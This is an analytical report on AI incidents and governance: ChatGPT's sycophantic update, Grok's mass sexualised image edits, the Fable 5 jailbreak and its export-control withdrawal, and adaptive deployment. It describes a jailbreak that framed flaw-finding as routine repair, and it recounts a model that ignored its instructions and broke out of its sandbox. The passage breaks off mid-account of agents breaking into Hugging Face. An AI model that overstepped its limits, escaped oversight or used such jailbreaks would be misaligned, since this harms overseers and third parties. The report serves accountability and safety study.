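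Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the employees who chat with each new model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

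OpenAI had good test results and launched despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test deserved less weight than it got because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. That took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and it would have lasted longer without a working earlier version to return to.

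OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to invite volunteers to try some models early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The account is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failure, but the promises show only what OpenAI intended.

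### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, the social network X offered its users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, according to a report from The Independent carried by Newswav. Without a jailbreak, a user could type a short request and Grok would undress the person in the photo or put them in a sexual pose.

Outsiders noticed within days. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, which detects AI-made content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it monitored on 31 December. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is a poor substitute for a company statement. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. People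 wore minimal clothing in 53% of them, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, later estimated the scale by using AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore overstates the finding by writing that there were "at least" 23,000.

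CCDH also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The New York Times (2026) used a more conservative method, counted only images of women, and still found 1.8 million.

X at first put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, but Futurism (2026) pointed out that subscribers could still undress people and that Grok's website still let anyone do so for free. On 14 January X added technical limits on undressing people in photos, but the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

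The paywall reduced the number of people who could use Grok to undress strangers in photos, but the company could have switched off the editing of real people's photos altogether. CCDH's estimate implies about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If that rate was steady, Grok made about a million between 5 January, when the British regulator first contacted X, and the paywall four days later.

This harm was much easier to foresee than ChatGPT's flattery, since xAI had launched a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports under the act without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or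 three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, but X's three reports are public, so anyone can check whether they mention Grok.

### Regulators and the EU ban

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and several other governments opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change, and Ofcom is examining whether X did. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission ordered X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role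 in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom's case had only reached the decision stage by mid-October, and Vergnolle treats the Commission's investigation as still open in December. Investigations this slow may deter other companies, but they cannot stop a feature in its first week.

The EU's Council and Parliament also added a new ban during 2026, which has applied since 2 December. The Commission had not proposed one in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considered existing law sufficient (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*).

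The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from marketing AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images if its provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards have to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report, so a company can no longer safely ignore complaints that its tool undresses people. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

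For adults, the ban applies to images of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but not to realistic images that keep the intimate parts covered. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, so a system that made only those might be legal under this rule. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the Digital Services Act against X. She has a point about X, but that act places its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while the ban also applies to small apps.

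### Which signals to collect, and who acts on them

Customer satisfaction was misleading in both cases. ChatGPT's testers liked the flattering version, and Grok's users got the images they asked for, so developers need evidence besides customer satisfaction.

| Signal | What it showed, or could have shown | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | ChatGPT's flattery, within days | Users who enjoy the flattery, and victims who never see the image |
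| Usage patterns | How many photo edits undressed someone | Anything that nobody thought to count |
| Outside studies | The scale of Grok's images, a week after launch | Private conversations |
| Incident databases | What went wrong with other companies' products | The first weeks, because entries tend to follow news reports |

Researchers could study Grok from outside because it posted its images publicly on X, but they could not see ChatGPT conversations. Even public material can be hard to study. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

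Incident databases are slow and need checking. The OECD's database has two entries for the Grok case, both dated 23 January, nine days after the last restriction. One is OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). The other, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images non-consensual, although CCDH's definition depended on what an image showed, not on whether the person had agreed. Such a database is more useful to a company planning an image editor that wants to know what went wrong with earlier ones.

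A developer can also review a random sample of its product's output. If 0.5% of images are sexualised images of children, as CCDH estimated for Grok, an employee who reviews 1,000 random images has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. At ten seconds an image, that takes less than three hours. If the rate was similar on the first day, one person could have found the problem by the end of 29 December.

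Whoever reads these signals must be able to act on them. OpenAI's uneasy testers could only advise against a launch. It would be better to send complaints, usage counts, samples and outside reports to one small group with access to specialists in mental health and child protection. That group should be able to order a rollback without the consent of the team that built the feature.

The group should set its triggers before launch, when nobody has a success to defend. One confirmed sexual image of a child should be enough to switch off an image feature. A single flattering answer is weak evidence of a wider problem, so the trigger for flattery could be a rise, for example from 1% to 2%, in the share of sampled conversations in which the model endorses a plainly harmful plan. The threshold can be low when a rollback disrupts users little, as the return to the previous GPT-4o did for most users.

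### Turning an incident into a test

Most threat models begin with an attacker, but one that covers the GPT-4o case would begin with a user who describes a bad plan. The model praises the plan, and the user carries it out. The praise is the easiest step to test before release. Testers can describe the same plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether its verdict changes.

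Tests that copy an incident too closely will miss similar harms. Grok's users also asked it to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini and to show women in scenes that suggested physical assault, according to Indicator. A test set limited to nudity would not cover those requests. The threat model should define the harm more broadly, as degrading images of real people made without their consent. Testers should also keep some examples out of training to check that the model has learned more than the test.

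Developers then have to run the new tests on every update, because OpenAI's flattering version came from a change the company had expected to be minor. Testing whether a model will generate sexual images of children raises a legal problem, since a tester who succeeds has produced illegal material. The EU regulation allows for such red-teaming where national law provides a defence. Elsewhere, developers may have to test with harmless substitutes, such as requests to change an adult's clothing.

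### Slow harms, private conversations and people outside the product

Some harms build up too gradually to cause a burst of complaints. Suppose 10 in 10,000 users go through a mental-health crisis in any month, and a flattering model raises this to 11. Among 500 million users, that is 50,000 more crises a month. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in an A/B test, OpenAI would need about 1.6 million people in each group, and it would have to know which of them had a crisis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy followed a New York Times article about people whom chatbot conversations had sent "spiraling". Reporters can identify such cases by talking to the people and their families. A developer could get closer to this kind of evidence by paying a group of volunteers to answer questions about their lives over several months.

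Looking for flattery also means examining private conversations, often very personal ones. The EU regulation suggests that providers track misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy law. Software can classify conversations and report only the totals, though it will miss anything it wasn't set up to detect. Using conversations shared by volunteers avoids the legal problem, but volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. X had a much easier task, because it could have counted images that Grok had already posted in public.

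People who do not use a product have the least chance of being heard. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how Grok's users made their images from ordinary photos posted online. The people in those photos had no feedback button in the product, and many may not have known that the images existed. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, but confirmed live manipulated images of only eight, all women. They argue that EU rules fail victims partly because victims have to find and report the images themselves, and they want regulators to act on their own initiative.

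Developers can take complaints from people without an account, and can treat a request to undress someone in a photo as a sign that there is a victim, even if nobody complains. Switching off the feature does not remove the images it has already made, so the platform also has to find and delete them. Shultz and colleagues note that British and American rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

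## How governments step in: the Fable 5 withdrawal and the standing rules

Ofcom opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026 and reached the decision stage only in October. In June, the US government took about a day to get a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5, off the market. No US law set out how to withdraw an AI model, so the government used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from reaching other countries.

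### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for security reviews of advanced AI models. Anthropic welcomed the order but released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June, before the review process existed, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. But a source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

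Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the guardrails on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what followed in *The week that changed AI*, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon's researchers got the model to give them information that could help in a cyberattack, and they notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

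Officials spent much of Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a Commerce Department letter requiring government permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after Fable 5 went on sale, it had switched both models off for everyone.

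### Four accounts of one jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays her account that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in some code, but complied when the researchers presented the work as routine repair. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs also showed where the flaws were.

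The table compares four accounts of the episode. Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, on the evening of the shutdown. Two accounts give the government's side, one from unnamed officials and the other from David Sacks, a White House adviser. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Sacks's post. The fourth account is *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS.

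| Account | How serious the jailbreak was | What happened before the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Minor: it exposed a few simple, known flaws that other public models can also find | Officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| US government | A threat to national security | Officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused |
| Amazon | Useful to attackers, though Jassy said he was worried about every company's leading models | Its researchers notified Anthropic; the company won't describe its talks with officials |
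| CNAS | Contested | Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access |

### How much the jailbreak gave attackers

Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with weaker models. By 30 June it had confirmed that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a result that Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

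About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws and that several other models could review code in the same way. Moussouris called the behaviour the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders.

These arguments show that the answers in Amazon's report were ordinary, but not that the technique could produce only ordinary answers. If a strong model and a weak one both find ten easy flaws, the strong model might still find an eleventh that the weak one misses. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only routine defensive work within Fable 5's safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described covered only the flaws in the report. A better test would have applied the technique to code containing flaws that weaker models miss. If Fable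 5 had found them, the jailbreak would have given attackers real uplift.

The government seems to have worried more about the model's underlying ability than about the answers in the report. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, any jailbreak of Fable 5 is alarming, because someone might extend it to reach more of the model's abilities. Anthropic replies that most jailbreaks are narrow and expose little of what a model can do. Which side was right depends on how far this jailbreak could be extended, and neither has published evidence on that.

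The UK's AI Security Institute had also got past Fable 5's guardrails. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, that the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which can also be true if the Institute's method worked on a limited range of requests. But it was already known that a skilled team could get past the guardrails when Amazon did it. That makes the emergency harder to justify, and it makes Anthropic's description of its guardrails sound a little generous.

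### What else remains disputed

Accounts differ even on the 90-minute deadline. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began after the letter arrived. The Axios version is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the controls, and Anthropic took more than four hours to shut the models down after receiving the letter.

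Sacks's statement that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model is hard to interpret without knowing how much time he had. In 90 minutes, a company could withdraw a model or send its requests to a weaker one, but it could not retrain a classifier, which usually takes Anthropic at least a day. CNAS's remark that Anthropic did not fix the problem immediately is therefore accurate but does little to show whether the company was careless.

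None of these accounts mentions whether Anthropic offered a temporary measure, such as sending all code-security work to Opus 4.8 until it had a new classifier. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had started on a fix or paused access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. If that is true, Anthropic misjudged the situation, even if it was right about the jailbreak.

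It is also unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy's warning as almost accidental. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much better reason to act quickly, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

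Some of the government's motives were probably unrelated to the jailbreak. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer guardrails and so didn't need a jailbreak of Fable 5.

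Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. The public record does not show whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

### A separate claim on social media

Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak on social media soon after the release, but it was a different finding from Amazon's. Axios and Fortune trace the government's order to Amazon, not to him.

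The two findings also concerned different layers of protection. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that he had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, a method that works on nearly all language models but does not disable the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Amazon's technique produced code-security work that the classifiers should have blocked, so Anthropic had to train a new classifier.

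Anthropic also said that a review of recent usage had found no one getting dangerous content past the guardrails. Outsiders cannot check this, and reviewers can find only what they know how to recognise. But Pliny's screenshots did not show that he had reached anything a classifier was meant to block.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend of 13 June. By the following Tuesday the talks had stalled, with officials reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a more achievable goal, a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

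On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). He said publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most*).

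In between, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders. If the 99% figure is accurate, she was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, though the figure covers only the technique in the report.

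Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new guardrails and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the 18 days of controls seem to have achieved little beyond the new classifier and Anthropic's promises. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and outsiders can't check it against the tests.

The controls were also a poor match for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have locked out citizens of allied countries while leaving the jailbreak available to American criminals. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI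 systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

The intervention also affected OpenAI, which at the White House's request first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. An official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Meserole had testified eight days before the order that the newest models' hacking abilities were in line with a trend of nearly two years, so other developers were likely to reach that level soon and come under the rule.

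### What the standing rules require

The table lists the main rules that now apply, or soon will, to a company in Anthropic's position, though only the first three are law.

| Rule | When a developer has to reassess a model | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can order a change or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Before release; under the code, also when new evidence undermines the last assessment, and generally every six months for its most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
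| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, with a yearly review of its safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody under this law, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | 72 hours | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines |
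| US testing framework that followed the 2 June order | Before release, if the developer takes part | No legal duty | Nobody under the framework |
| White House accord of September 2026 | When its internal or external auditors review it | No legal duty | Nobody under the accord |
| Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute | Whenever the Institute and the developer agree | No legal duty | Nobody |

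The EU rules are the strictest. They place extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that do not sign it have to show compliance by other means. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and can require the provider to add guardrails, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

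California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. Their laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't let either state pull a model from the market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law.

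Illinois's SB 315 and a second California bill, SB 813, rely on outside checkers. SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's legal summary in *United States*. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but the private bodies would also have had a reason to be lenient, because developers could choose the least demanding one.

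The US testing framework is difficult to judge because few people have seen it. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed as open questions how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives later that month is also voluntary. It consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

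### Which rules respond to new evidence

Amazon's finding is a useful test of these rules because it was new evidence about an unchanged model that was already on sale. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report it. The law's "critical safety incidents" are mostly harms that have already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. They don't include a jailbreak that a friendly company finds. The law also requires a new public report when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, but not when outsiders learn something about an existing one.

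SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published frameworks. If a framework promises a new assessment after a serious jailbreak, the state can enforce that promise. How far the law responds to a jailbreak therefore depends on what the company has promised, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The EU code is better suited to Amazon's finding. A signatory must update its assessment when it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A jailbreak that exposed dangerous abilities would qualify even if nobody had used it. Anthropic would probably have argued that the one Amazon found did not qualify, and the Commission could then have run its own tests on the model. This process has little track record because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August. The Commission also spent most of 2026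 investigating X over Grok without reaching a decision.

Reporting deadlines matter most when several companies' models share a weakness. Suppose attackers use a jailbroken model to damage a water utility, and the same jailbreak works on a second company's model. If the next attack takes 200 hours of continuous work with the second model, attackers could finish it within California's 15-day (360-hour) deadline, before officials could warn the second company, but not within New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline helps the first victim, because both start only after the harm.

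Illinois's audits are annual, so they respond slowly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, had replaced its biology and cybersecurity guardrails by September, and was selling Fable 5.2 by December. An auditor might find that the company had followed its rules for a model it no longer sold. The audits could still show whether the company generally keeps its promises, which changes less from month to month.

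Pre-release testing by the US government is the closest thing to a one-time approval. Officials can examine a model and its guardrails before millions of people use them, but the results become outdated as attackers invent new methods. Anthropic's promises of 30 June go somewhat further. The company said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for government testing, and join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order set up. It promised to act quickly but gave no deadline in hours, and it can withdraw these promises.

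The UK's Institute can retest a model whenever its methods improve, so it learns quickly, but developers are free to ignore its findings. California can enforce its rules, but it learns little from them about a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone.

A responsive rule also needs a way to be relaxed. The government did lift the June controls in response to new evidence, after Anthropic built a new classifier and made its promises. But the letter that imposed them gave no specific details of the danger, so Anthropic could not know what evidence would end them. CNAS proposes a standing process in which the government would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants, and run it against other companies' models before deciding how dangerous it is. That would have tested Anthropic's main claim, that weaker models could do the same, within days. Officials would then choose a response, ranging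 from a patch, through broader corrections to the guardrails or identity checks, to cutting off public access.

The process would need staff, and CAISI is small. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 40 people and nothing else. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Without published results, developers and customers can't tell whether a later decision to restrict a model is based on evidence or politics, which was the main suspicion in June.

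### Proposals since October

The main argument in Washington is now over who should be able to stop a model, and on what grounds. Several summer proposals would have given that power to the executive branch. A bipartisan bill in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

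Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, sets a much higher bar. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

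Under that bill, the June order would have required a court hearing, and on the public evidence the government would probably have lost. The hearing would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary order. But the same test could also leave a dangerous model on sale, because the worst effects of a jailbreak are hard to prove before they happen, and attackers can use an exploit the day they get it. A temporary restriction that expires unless a judge confirms it within a few days would deal with both problems better than either the June order or Anthropic's draft.

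The draft's other provisions respond better to evidence. Outside evaluators would review each large developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Amodei proposed further measures on 30 November, including giving evaluators access like that of employees and requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to examine the model, but its length doesn't depend on what they find.

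A different proposal, the unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels are modeled on the categories that the United States uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and review safeguards as the companies build them.

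The examiners are the most responsive part of these proposals because they would see a model before release and could re-examine it after a jailbreak without waiting for the company to report it. The public would also no longer have to trust companies' ratings of their own models, including Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding as minor.

The hazard levels may not adapt as well. A germ stays about as dangerous from one year to the next, so a laboratory can keep the same safeguards. The extra harm a model makes possible shrinks once anyone can download an equally good one, and it can grow suddenly when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The document gives a deadline for publishing the levels but none for revising them. If the agencies set the levels in 2027 and didn't revise them, they might soon be restricting defenders to keep a tool from attackers who already had it. Revising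 the levels yearly, with an emergency procedure for moving a single model up or down, would reduce that problem.

Congress has not passed any of this. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties wrote in July, would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier federal draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Meanwhile, on 18 November, California published recommendations for its own legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according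 to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will have at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump could veto any that pass, and he has objected to anything that might slow the AI industry down.

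## Is an adaptive process good enough? The argument and its limits

Until Congress acts, Americans rely mostly on developers to manage the risks. Developers do this through an adaptive process, releasing a model under set conditions and adjusting its safeguards as evidence comes in. The case for trusting this process depends on five claims.

1. People can learn about some harms only by using the model.
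2. Someone will notice the signs of harm in time.
3. The developer can still correct the release.
4. The harm done before the correction is bearable.
5. The people in charge will act on the signs.

The need to learn from use gives developers a reason to release a model before they fully understand it. The other four claims are meant to show that doing so is safe, and the argument fails if any of them is false. If each of the four had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

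### Some harms appear only in use

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem the "dilemma of control". In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this partly to interest groups that have grown up around the technology and obstruct control.

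Collingridge proposed making reversible decisions instead of trying to improve predictions. An adaptive process applies the same idea to AI models.

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of models and using the experience with each to make the next one safer. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that this gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's early experience supports the claim that developers learn from how people use a model. The company opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and according to its *Language model safety and misuse*, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

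OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. Staff told a model that could work alone for very long periods to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The task's public instructions asked for a post on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, whereas earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

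OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. In replays of some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. But the users were a limited, monitored group of employees, so the evidence does not show that a developer must release a model publicly to learn about it. The need to learn also does not excuse a release whose harms are obvious beforehand, as they were with Grok's photo editing.

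Learning from use also assumes that the next model will resemble the last. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that AI is improving exponentially and precautions can stop working from one model to the next, so a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late. For example, if an ability doubled every six months and a developer took six months to notice a harm and redesign its guardrails, the new guardrails would suit a model with half the latest model's ability.

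Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's remedy would help here too, since an early rule that expires unless renewed does less lasting damage if it is wrong.

### The Hugging Face break-in

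In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, without the full safeguards it puts on its public products. During the tests, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

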